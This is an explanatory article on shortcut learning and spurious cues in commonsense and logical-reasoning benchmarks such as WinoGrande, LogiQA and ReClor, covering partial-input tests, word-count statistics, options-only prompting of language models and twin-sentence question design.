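# Shortcut learning and spurious cues in commonsense and reasoning benchmarks

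## What a shortcut is and how WinoGrande and LogiQA questions work

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models by the share each one gets right. Many benchmarks for language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, are meant to test more than fluency. They might test commonsense knowledge of how objects and people behave, or the ability to draw a conclusion from a few statements. In shortcut learning, a model learns to get the right answers without using the ability being tested. Its score then overstates that ability, and researchers can't detect this from the score alone.

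WinoGrande tests commonsense with questions whose answers depend on facts that the question leaves out, while LogiQA tests deduction with questions meant to be answerable from the passage alone. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing. The accuracy of random guessing, called the chance level, is 50% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, and 25% on LogiQA, which has four.

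### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a feature of a question's wording or format that predicts the right answer without the intended reasoning. Researchers also call it an artifact or a spurious correlation. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that uses a cue and fails when the cue is absent or reversed. A dataset can contain many cues that a particular model doesn't use.

The standard account of shortcut learning is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout very well, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned positions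 instead of shapes. An ordinary test would not have caught this, because researchers usually make a test set by holding back a random part of the data, so any cue in the training questions is also in the test questions. To find out whether a model relies on a cue, researchers need a test set in which that cue is removed or reversed.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. Nobody will dispute the intended rule in the stars and moons example, but the question matters more for language, because the same information can be a spurious cue in one benchmark and a legitimate part of the answer in another.

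Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe several cues that models use as shortcuts. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, models tend to answer "contradiction" when they see a word like "no" or "never". In reading comprehension, they match words between the question and the passage. If the answers in the training data usually appear at the same sentence position in the passage, models learn to rely on that position.

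A reader looking for cues can spot some of them in a single question. For example, in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the test-taker has to say who "they" are. The word "predators" appears with "lions" far more often than with "zebras" in English text, so a program that has only counted words can choose "lions" without using the information about who ate whom.

Other cues show up only across thousands of questions. Suppose a monkey loves playing with the balls and ignores the blocks "because he found them exciting". The right answer is the balls, and if "exciting" becomes "dull" it is the blocks. Neither toy is associated with either word, so the question looks sound. But Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, found that their question writers had fallen into a pattern of treating one option favourably and the other unfavourably, with a pleasant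 or unpleasant last word to match. A model trained on enough of these questions can learn to match the pleasant word to the favoured option. That rule doesn't help when Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school", because neither boy is described favourably or unfavourably. Sakaguchi and colleagues think that writers repeat such patterns without noticing, which is why telling them to avoid cues does not remove this kind. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* that checks on individual questions miss these cues too.

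### How a model comes to the questions

Whether a model can learn a cue that runs through a dataset depends on how it is exposed to the dataset. The researchers who built WinoGrande and LogiQA worked mostly with BERT and RoBERTa, the standard models of 2018 to 2020. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google pre-trained a network on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it, meaning they added a single output layer and continued training on labelled examples of one task. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT had been undertrained, since training much the same design more thoroughly gave better results.

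Fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of answered questions by the same writers as the test questions, so the model learns the writers' habits along with the task. Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user just gives the model the question, perhaps with instructions and a few solved examples. Researchers test most of today's much larger models this way, and these models score far higher than BERT and RoBERTa did.

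A prompted model that has never seen the dataset cannot have learned its writers' habits. It still has the word associations it learned in pre-training, and the solved examples in its prompt can introduce other cues. Du and colleagues describe models that favour the answer that appears most often among the examples, or the answer in a particular position. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work on shortcuts in this setting and uses essentially the older definition, a simple decision rule that does not hold up outside the cases where it happens to work. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or their answers in a model's training data, can expose even a prompted model to the dataset.

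All of these models turn a piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Texts that a model treats alike get similar embeddings. Counting words will not find a pattern like the one in the monkey question, because the pattern isn't tied to any single word, but it can show up in the embeddings.

### The Winograd schema

WinoGrande takes its form from an older and much smaller test. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed that test in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, describes it more fully. In its best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the test-taker has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the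 trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase.

A pair like this is a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, who published the original example in 1972. Each sentence mentions two people or things and contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. The sentences are twins, nearly identical except for one word or phrase that changes the right answer. To get both right, a reader has to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small, and neither sentence includes that information.

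The sentences were paired in the hope that word statistics could not solve the test, for reasons that Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Suppose a program always picks the noun nearest the pronoun. The nouns are in the same order in both sentences of a pair, so the program gives the same answer twice and is wrong once. The same is true of any clue that does not depend on the changed word. Since the test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, such a program's expected score is 50%. The changed word is little help either, because "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts. Levesque and colleagues hoped the test would be "Google-proof", meaning that a large body of English text would not help much, provided that nobody had posted the answers on the web.

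This argument fails when the changed word is itself the cue, as Levesque and colleagues recognized. They warned against a schema in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic. A subtler case is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast". Both vehicles can go fast, but racecars and speed often appear together in text. Levesque and colleagues fixed this by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

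Knowing that racecars are fast is also common sense, but it does not answer the question. If the school bus zooms by the racecar instead, the thing going so fast is the bus, but the association still favors the racecar. Levesque and colleagues identify the same flaw: the test-taker can choose between the parties without considering how the sentence relates them.

However, no one enforced the rule strictly. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) measured how often the original collection broke it. They gave three annotators only the clause with the pronoun and the two candidate answers, and asked whether one candidate had a strong association with the clause that the other lacked. A question counted as associative only if all three agreed, and 37 of the 273 questions (13.5%) met that standard. The annotators split on another 42, so a less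 strict standard would have produced a higher figure. In one associative question, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which points to the roof because people seldom repair trees. The lions and zebras example comes from a later, looser collection that undergraduates wrote.

Part of the difficulty is that the rule is vague. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the test's creators, asked in which body of text the words should not occur together, and found no good answer. Writing schemas was also slow. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three an hour.

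The small size that resulted blurs the chance level. If a program guesses on all 273 questions, its number of right answers *X* follows a binomial distribution, and Trichelair and colleagues work out the probability of a score above 55%, which takes more than 150 right answers:

P(*X* > 150) = 1 − 0.5²⁷³ · Σ C(273, *i*), summed over *i* = 0 to 150, ≈ 0.04

With ten programs guessing at random, the probability that at least one scores above 55% rises to about 0.37. A method that scores a few points above chance on the original schemas may just have been lucky.

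The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find tricks for this narrow kind of ambiguity without making progress on understanding language. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence wanted to collect a large number of Winograd-style questions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote about 77,000 questions as twin sentences, under rules that encouraged variety and discouraged word association. The researchers wanted questions about people in social situations and about physical objects. Three other workers then checked each question. It passed if most of them chose the right option, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words around the pronoun did not reveal the answer.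 About 53,000 questions passed. An algorithm then searched these for dataset-wide cues, and the published dataset has 43,972 questions, of which 1,767 form the test set. Random guessing is very unlikely to score at least 55% on a test of that size, because 55% is more than four standard deviations above the expected score of 50%.

WinoGrande replaces the pronoun in the original format with a blank, and the two options are the nouns that could fill it. For example, "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the ___ is too large" has the options "trophy" and "suitcase". In the question about Robert and Samuel, the reader has to realize, without being told in the sentence, that both boys need to be at school at about the same time and that getting up later leaves less time before then.

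### LogiQA, LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor

*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) takes its questions from China's national civil service examination, which tests candidates' critical thinking and problem solving. Liu and colleagues collected 13,918 raw items and removed those that did not have exactly four options or that included an image or table. They also removed duplicates and questions containing the keywords "underlined" or "sort sentences", which depend on a layout that plain text loses, leaving 8,678 questions. Five professional translators put these into English, and three proofreaders sent back any translations they found inadequate.

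Each LogiQA item has a short paragraph, a question and four options. In one item, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack, and the task is to choose the statement that follows. The correct option is that someone supervises a person who earns less than he does, which is true of David and Jack. The wrong options are that Jack earns more than Mark, that David and Mark earn the same, and that someone supervises a person who earns more than he does. The first of these is likely in a real company, but none of them follows, because the paragraph gives no information about Mark's pay.

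Other items give an argument and ask for the missing premise. In one, the stated premise is that no one in dormitory area A is a textile worker, and the conclusion is that some people in workshop B do not live in area A. The missing premise is that some textile workers work in workshop B. Liu and colleagues sorted the test questions into five types of deduction, such as reasoning about categories ("all", "some", "no") and about conditions ("if", "only if"), and many questions involve more than one. They write that such questions "do not rely heavily on external knowledge" and that the passage contains most of the necessary facts. Some questions may therefore require outside knowledge as well as logic.

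Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) revised the dataset in *LogiQA 2.0: An Improved Dataset for Logical Reasoning in Natural Language Understanding*. They added questions, had professionals redo the translation, and removed items with distinctively Chinese cultural content, such as idioms, that English readers would need outside knowledge to understand. They also converted the material into about 35,000 natural language inference pairs, in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The chance level for a balanced set is 50% with these two possible answers and 25% with the original four, so scores on the two formats are not comparable. Both versions of LogiQA are still in use. The original is one of two test sets in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) reports tests on 500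 questions from each format of LogiQA 2.0.

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) collects 6,138 logic questions from practice exams and from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. It reduces each question's five options to four by deleting a wrong one at random. Many of the questions ask for a flaw in an argument, or for a fact that would strengthen or weaken it.

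### Where outside knowledge belongs

Outside knowledge means facts that the question does not state, whether the model remembers them or somebody adds them to its input. A commonsense question must require outside knowledge, while a logic question must be answerable without it. If the WinoGrande question stated that both boys have to be at school by ten, answering it would take only arithmetic. None of the four LogiQA options would follow without the paragraph's statement that David earns more than Jack.

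The two kinds of question are therefore vulnerable to different cues. A model can answer a commonsense question correctly without the right knowledge by using an association between one option and a nearby word and ignoring the rest of the sentence. It can answer a logic question correctly without using the premises if, for example, the wording of the right option gives it away or that option shares more words with the passage than the others do.

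Real knowledge of the world can also be a shortcut in logic questions. One LogiQA passage says that a country can raise its education to a new stage only if the government strengthens basic schooling, and that standing out among nations requires strong education. The right option is that a country that wants to stand out should strengthen basic schooling. Many people would choose that option without reading the passage. In the salary question, however, the common expectation that bosses earn more than their staff favours the wrong option about Jack and Mark. A model that relies on world knowledge gets the schooling question right and the salary question wrong, without reasoning from the premises in either.

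## Testing whether part of a question gives away the answer

A benchmark builder can look for spurious cues by testing how well a method that cannot do the intended reasoning scores on the questions. The simplest checks involve only counting. The builder compares the words and lengths of right and wrong options, and measures how often the option that shares the most words with the passage is correct. The builder then runs partial-input tests, which check whether a model still beats chance when it gets only part of each question. That part might be the options alone, the question and options without the passage, or a few words around the blank in a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Counting comes first because its results are easy to interpret. When a trained model beats chance, it may be unclear which cue it found.

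### Counting words and lengths

Yu and colleagues split the answer options in ReClor's training set into words and word pieces, then calculated what share of each one's uses were in correct options. One option in four is correct, so a word unrelated to correctness should have a share of about 25%. Among words with at least twenty uses, "motive" had the highest share, with 65.2% of its 23 uses in correct options. "Thereby" had 56.0% of 25 uses, and "consequence" had 52.4% of 21. Correct options were also about 6% longer than wrong ones on average.

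A standard test measures how surprising the figure for "motive" is. If *p̂* is the observed share, *p*₀ the expected share and *n* the number of uses, then

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*) = (0.652 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 23) ≈ 4.5

The observed share is about four and a half standard deviations above the expected one. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor with only 23 uses. An exact binomial calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 18,000 that 15 or more of the 23 uses would fall in correct options by chance. That is still small, but more than ten times the probability implied by a z of 4.5.

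This is weak evidence because nobody picked "motive" in advance; it came top of a long list. ReClor has a vocabulary of 26,576 words. If each had 23 uses and none gave anything away, one or two would still do as well as "motive" by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For a 1% level and 26,576 words, it raises the required z to about 4.95, and "motive" falls short. Yu and colleagues considered only words with at least twenty uses, which makes the list much shorter. Even so, by the exact calculation "motive" would pass a corrected 5% test only if the list had fewer than about 900 words. Exam writers might have a reason to put "motive" in right options, since attacking an opponent's motives is a well-known fallacy, but the count doesn't establish that the word is a cue. Even a genuine cue with 23 uses can affect at most 23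 of the 4,638 training questions.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use the same test to decide which correlations count as cues. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should on its own carry any information about the answer, and they call tasks with this property competency problems. "Amazing" appears more often in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, and a company sorting reviews should use that fact. But a competent reader also understands "amazing" in a sarcastic review, so Gardner and colleagues treat the correlation as spurious in a test of understanding. They acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary which features, such as single words, count as simple.

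Logic questions show how strict this rule is. In one ReClor question about a method of teaching children to read, a wrong option claims that the method "invariably succeeds" in teaching one skill, while the right option claims only that some children who learn by it "are not prevented" from learning another. A cautious claim follows from a given set of premises more easily than a sweeping one, so words like "some" have a logical reason to appear in right options. These words still count as cues under the rule, because a model can choose the cautious option without reading the passage.

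Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more questions from the same writers doesn't help. Suppose a word is equally common with two possible answers, but writers discard a fraction *r* of their examples that pair it with the first answer, and write new ones. The two kinds of example then occur in the ratio 1 − *r* to 1, so the word goes with the second answer in 1/(2 − *r*) of its uses, or 52.6% if *r* is 0.1. More examples leave this share unchanged but shrink the random variation around it. In a test of 28,000 words at a corrected 1% level, the imbalance is far too small to detect at 1,000 uses of the word but becomes detectable at about 8,900. A larger dataset therefore has more words that fail the test, and it gives a model more evidence from which to learn the writers' habits.

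Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large set of natural language inference pairs, where the expected share is one third because there are three possible answers. Earlier researchers had ranked words only by the strength of their association with an answer, which misses common words with a slight association, such as "for" and "to", which lean towards the "neutral" answer. To test whether such words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words as the whole input. On average, the model assigned 8 to 15 percentage points more probability to an answer when the word had a high z for that answer than when it had a low one. The difference was only 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on about a hundredth as much data. Single-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't show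 how much these words matter inside a real sentence.

### Matching words with the passage

When a question comes with a passage, another simple rule is to choose the option that shares the most words with the passage. Liu and colleagues tried this on LogiQA's 867 test questions and got 28.37% right, against a chance level of 25%. Random guessing on 867 questions gives scores with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the rule scored 2.3 standard deviations above chance. Word overlap is at most a weak cue in LogiQA. A more elaborate rule that also compares phrases got 22.51%.

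All the models leaned towards options that overlapped with the passage, although doing so gains very little in this dataset. Liu and colleagues marked the option that best matched each passage and counted how often each model chose it. BERT chose it on 34.23% of the questions and RoBERTa on 32.08%. The highest figure was 40.74%, for the co-matching network, an older design that scores how well each option matches the passage. A model that ignored overlap, matched RoBERTa's accuracy and spread its errors evenly would have chosen the best-matching option on about 25% of questions. Counting cues in the data would not have revealed the models' bias towards overlap.

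### Taking away the passage

A model that sees only part of each question can find cues that nobody thought to look for. Researchers in natural language inference began using this kind of test around 2018, according to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They trained classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair, and the classifiers beat chance, even though judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The tester chooses which part to keep, removes the rest from both the training and test questions, trains a new model on what is left, and tests it.

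A raw score from such a test is hard to interpret, because a model gets some questions right by luck. It helps to compare the margins above chance:

surviving share = (partial score − chance) / (full score − chance)

On LogiQA, RoBERTa scored 35.31% with the full input and 28.92% without the passage. Its margin above chance fell from 10.31 points to 3.92, leaving 38% of it. Removing the question lowered accuracy less than removing the passage did, which Liu and colleagues attribute to similarity among the questions. They conclude that the dataset has no strong bias, and in support they cite RoBERTa's drops on two commonsense benchmarks, from 67.1% to 55.9% on Cosmos QA and from 66.0% to 52.7% on Social IQa.

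A smaller share of the above-chance margin survived on LogiQA than on Cosmos QA (73%, with four options per question) or Social IQa (59%, with three). That supports Liu and colleagues' reading, but their evidence is thin. With 867 questions, a score of 28.92% has a 95% margin of error of about three points either way, so the surviving share could be anywhere from 9% to 67%, even before allowing for error in the full score. RoBERTa had also learned very little of the task. It scored 55% on questions about categories but only 17% to 23%, below chance, on each of the other four types of reasoning. A model that has barely learned from the full questions is a poor test of what the options give away. This RoBERTa, the smaller of the two standard sizes, found only weak cues in about 6,900 training questions, and a stronger model might find more.

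The answer options in ReClor give much more away. Yu and colleagues found that the larger version of RoBERTa scored 43.2% when given only the options, 45.8% with the question added, and 55.6% with the passage as well. Random guessing would score 25%, so the options alone accounted for 18.2 of the model's 30.6 points above chance, or 59%, even though they offer no legitimate basis for choosing an answer. The share was 58% for XLNet, another pre-trained model of the period, and 70% for BERT, both in their larger versions. The question adds little because many ReClor questions use stock wording, such as asking which option is an assumption that the argument requires.

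The share of above-chance accuracy that remains when a model sees only the answer options depends on the model as well as the data. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on RACE, a large set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils, before fine-tuning it on ReClor, its accuracy on full questions rose to 65.1%. The 18.2 points above chance that RoBERTa had scored from the options alone are only 45% of its new margin above chance. The options had not changed, so a falling share can mean that models are reading the passages better rather than that the benchmark has fewer cues.

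### ReClor's EASY and HARD questions

Yu and colleagues used the options-only test to sort their 1,000 test questions. They trained five models (GPT, GPT-2, and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) on the options alone, four times each with different random seeds. A question went into the EASY set if at least one model got it right in all four runs. Each model contributed between 200 and 245 questions, and together they put 440 in EASY. The remaining 560 formed the HARD set.

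| Who answered | All | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large), options alone | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa (large), question and options | 45.8% | 72.0% | 25.2% |
| RoBERTa (large), everything | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa (large), everything, trained on RACE first | 65.1% | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students, everything | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Even when given the whole question, weaker models did no better than guessing on the HARD set. GPT, for example, scored 73.0% on EASY and 23.8% on HARD. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are very good at exploiting cues and poor at reasoning. The students showed no such drop, but only ten took part, and each answered ten questions. Their percentages work out to 24 of 42 correct on EASY and 39 of 58 on HARD, and that difference could easily be luck.

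Part of the models' gap, though, comes from the way the split was made. On a dataset with no cues, a model that always chooses the option with the most commas will be right by chance on a quarter of the questions, and it will be right on the same quarter in all four runs. Those questions go into EASY, so the model scores 100% on EASY and 0% on HARD even though it has learned nothing useful.

Yu and colleagues chose four runs to prevent accidents of this sort. If the runs were independent, the probability of guessing one question right all four times would be (1/4)⁴, or 0.39%, which is about four questions in 1,000 for each model. But all four start from the same pre-trained model and use the same training questions, so a habit like counting commas can persist from run to run. Some of the 440 questions in EASY are probably there because a model's arbitrary habit happened to pick the right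 answer.

ReClor does contain cues, since the options-only models averaged 42% to 43% over the whole test, while a rule that counts commas would average 25%. But the HARD set is not a cue-free sample of ReClor. The sorting took out questions where the learned cue points to the right option and left in questions where it points to a wrong one, so a model that uses the cue even slightly will lose marks on HARD that it would not lose on a balanced test. The options-only scores fit this. The larger BERT scored 21.3% on HARD and the larger RoBERTa 22.5%, both a little below chance, though neither took part in the sorting. RoBERTa's 40.0% with the whole question therefore probably understates how well it would do without cues, just as its 75.5% on EASY overstates it.

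The split is more useful for comparing training methods. When RoBERTa was first trained on RACE, a reading comprehension dataset, its score rose by 14.3 points on HARD and only 3.4 on EASY. The larger gain came on questions where the options gave no help, which suggests that the model was using the passages.

### The words around the blank

The options-only test is of little use for WinoGrande. Twin sentences share the same two options, so the options alone can't favour either answer as long as both twins are present. A model could still exploit an association between an option and the nearby words, like the one between racecars and speed. Sakaguchi and colleagues tested for this by training models on only the end of each sentence, starting just before the blank. For the trophy question, the input would be "because the ___ is too large" and the two options, without the earlier statement that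 the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase.

BERT scored 51.9% on these fragments and RoBERTa 50.0%, compared with 64.9% and 79.1% on whole sentences. Scores from random guessing on this test set have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so neither result is distinguishable from chance. This is partly because the workers' checks and the filtering algorithm had already removed many predictable questions. The fragment test confirms that these steps worked against simple word association, at least for BERT and RoBERTa.

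It could not have detected the pattern in the monkey question, because the cue appears only when a model is given both halves of the sentence.

### Cues that only the whole question reveals

Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets to show how badly a partial-input test can miss such a cue. They started from SNLI, whose three answers are "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" and "neutral". They put one code word (A, C or E) in the first sentence and another (B, D or F) in the second. A with B always means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral. C and E are paired differently, so that every code word appears equally often with each answer.

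Either sentence's code word alone gives no information about the answer. In the extreme version, where the sentences contain only code words, a model that sees one sentence can do no better than chance. A model that sees both can score 100% by memorizing nine combinations. The dataset therefore passes a partial-input test on either sentence, even though solving it requires no understanding of language.

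SNLI also has a milder version of the problem. A BERT classifier got 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the second sentence alone. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the first sentence to the second, the score rose to 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the questions the model had been getting wrong, which researchers would normally call hard. In one of them, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying". With the noun "camera" added, the model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

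Feng and colleagues regard that as a cue because the noun looks useless to a person. The test is about what follows from the first sentence, and "camera" alone doesn't show what the boy was doing. Children do smile for cameras, so the model may have learned something true about the world, but it was still guessing the missing sentence from one word of it.

A partial-input test therefore checks whether a particular part of the question predicts the answer for a particular kind of model. A low score rules out only that possibility. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way to cheat, because a complete list would amount to a program that solves the task.

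Beating chance on part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that a model uses it when it sees the whole question. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws this distinction and tests directly whether a model uses a cue by moving the cue and changing nothing else, so that any change in the answer must come from the cue. The paper studies language models that judge where another AI system's work went wrong, but the method suits any benchmark. The 2023 work on attentiveness to partial inputs describes a similar approach in natural language inference, using altered examples to test whether models that see the full input ignore the first sentence. The 59% that survived on ReClor therefore measures how well a model can do from the options alone, but doesn't show how often RoBERTa relied on them when it had the passage.

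In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) ran stress experiments with pre-trained networks of the BERT era on several prominent commonsense benchmarks. They found most of the datasets problematic. The models relied on fragile features of the data and did not appear to learn the general task. This makes it harder to argue that models could use cues but don't, at least when researchers fine-tune them on the benchmark's own training questions.

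### Language models answering without the question

Prompted models can do better than a simple baseline when shown only the answer options, even though prompting doesn't teach them the question writers' habits. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested this on LLaMA-2 (70 billion parameters), Falcon, Mixtral and the small Phi-2, all of which have openly available weights. They used ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, which also showed only the options. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The best result was LLaMA-2's 58.5% accuracy on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

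In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style could give the answer away. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested three explanations for the other benchmarks.

The first possible explanation was contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test questions in training. One prompt showed the models a question with the right answer beside all four letters, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could reliably choose it. The models did about as well as guessing on this prompt and two similar ones. This is evidence against exact memorization of the test questions, though a model that had seen the questions with the options in another order would also fail.

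They then asked the models to judge each option on its own as true or false, to see whether some options look right in isolation. If a model called the right option true along with one other, it got half a mark, as if it had guessed between the two. On ARC and MMLU the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing options. An even number, for example, stands out only when the other three options are odd. On HellaSwag, however, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

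The remaining explanation for the options-only score was that the models inferred the missing question. LLaMA-2 wrote a question to fit each set of ARC options and then answered it. In a sample of cases where it reached the right option, 43 of its questions had an answer among the options, and 18 of those had the same meaning as the original question. When it reached a wrong option, none matched the original. The questions answered correctly with this two-step method overlapped only moderately with those answered correctly with the options-only prompt, so inferring the question cannot account for the whole score. Ordinary cues may account for the rest.

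Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level test called SuperGPQA. Every model beat chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. Writing out their reasoning before answering significantly improved the models' scores in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they had the question, and in 15 when they didn't. Longer reasoning added very little to the options-only scores. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-5 Mini, did almost as well without the question as with it, so the options alone may account for much of their ordinary scores on that benchmark.

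The team then read 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3. Some of it was shallow, as critics of multiple choice would expect. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another question asked for the best demonstration of a reaction that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose a glass bottle, which was wrong.

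More often the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or guessed the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Using shallow cues was associated with wrong answers on ARC, but there was no significant difference on MMLU.

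Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that answering correctly from the options alone is not always a flaw, since students with partial knowledge also work backwards from the options, which takes some of the knowledge being tested. They propose that benchmark builders read the models' reasoning to find bad questions, and make the options more alike where one stands out. Their argument relies on the written reasoning being a fair guide to how a model reached its answer. They checked this in three ways, including adding duplicate or absurd options to see whether the reasoning would mention them, and they treat the reasoning as tentative evidence. They also can't rule out that some questions were in the models' training data, although none of the questions the models guessed from the options matched an original word for word.

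Benchmark builders should treat questions that models answer through shortcuts differently from those they answer by inference. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, has three strong language models answer without the question and flags shortcuts by majority vote. Models were slightly less accurate on the flagged questions. They were far more accurate on the much broader group of questions they could answer from the options alone, by whatever means, than on the rest. Many questions in the broader group may simply be easy, so deleting all of them would make the benchmark harder without necessarily making it fairer.

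Difficulty also complicates attempts to measure contamination. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks, where they score at or above expert level. Given only the four options, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions, and models with higher scores reconstructed more. These models may have seen the benchmarks, or they may be good at inferring what an examiner would ask. Easier questions are also easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When the models were instead given the questions without the options, their scores fell, and the average gap between larger and smaller models from the same company widened from 10.1 points to 13.4, so the options had been helping the smaller models more.

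A model may score above chance on part of a question by inferring the rest. That is a reasonable defence of a knowledge test, but not of LogiQA or ReClor, where the missing part is the passage and the right option is supposed to follow from its premises. A model that gets LogiQA's schooling question right from the options alone may have guessed the passage quite well, but only from general knowledge. In a logic benchmark, a score above chance without the passage suggests a problem with the questions, even if the model guessed intelligently.

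## Writing questions in matched pairs and scoring the pairs together

A benchmark builder who writes every question as half of a twin pair can balance many cues without having to find them first. Suppose a dataset consists entirely of pairs like the trophy and the suitcase, with the two options in the same order in both sentences. Both twins contain the word "suitcase", but the right answer is the first option in one and the second option in the other. If a shared word goes with the first option in a share *p* of one half of the dataset, it goes with the first option in 1 − *p* of the other half. Its overall share is

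[*p* + (1 − *p*)] / 2 = 1/2

whatever *p* is. The same holds for every phrase and every combination of words that both twins contain. It also limits the damage from writers' habits. A writer who nearly always makes the last person mentioned the right answer has to write a twin in which the answer is the other person.

### When the changed word carries the cue

The guarantee covers only the words the twins share, so the changed word can still be a cue. In the lions question, "predators" goes with lions and "meaty", which replaces it in the twin, goes with zebras, so a program that only counts which words appear together gets both sentences right.

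Even experts find such associations hard to avoid. Ernest Davis abandoned a schema that began "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", because people say "foolish mistake" much more often than "foolish book". Kocijan and colleagues found the same flaw in a schema that was included in the original collection, in which Joe sells his house, buys a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". In May 2021 Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house".

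Pairing also doesn't remove dataset-wide patterns that involve the changed word. In the monkey question, a model can get both twins right by matching the pleasant or unpleasant last word to the option described that way. Writing in pairs can't remove such combinations of shared and changed words, because the answer to a sound question also depends on a combination of the two.

### WinoGrande's writing rules

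Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore tried to vary what people wrote by giving each worker a random article from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and having them pick one or more "anchor" words from it at random. Both twins had to contain the anchor, which could not be a function word such as "the" or "of". The idea drew on psychological work suggesting that well-chosen constraints help people be creative. In pilot tests, the rule made the topics much more diverse.

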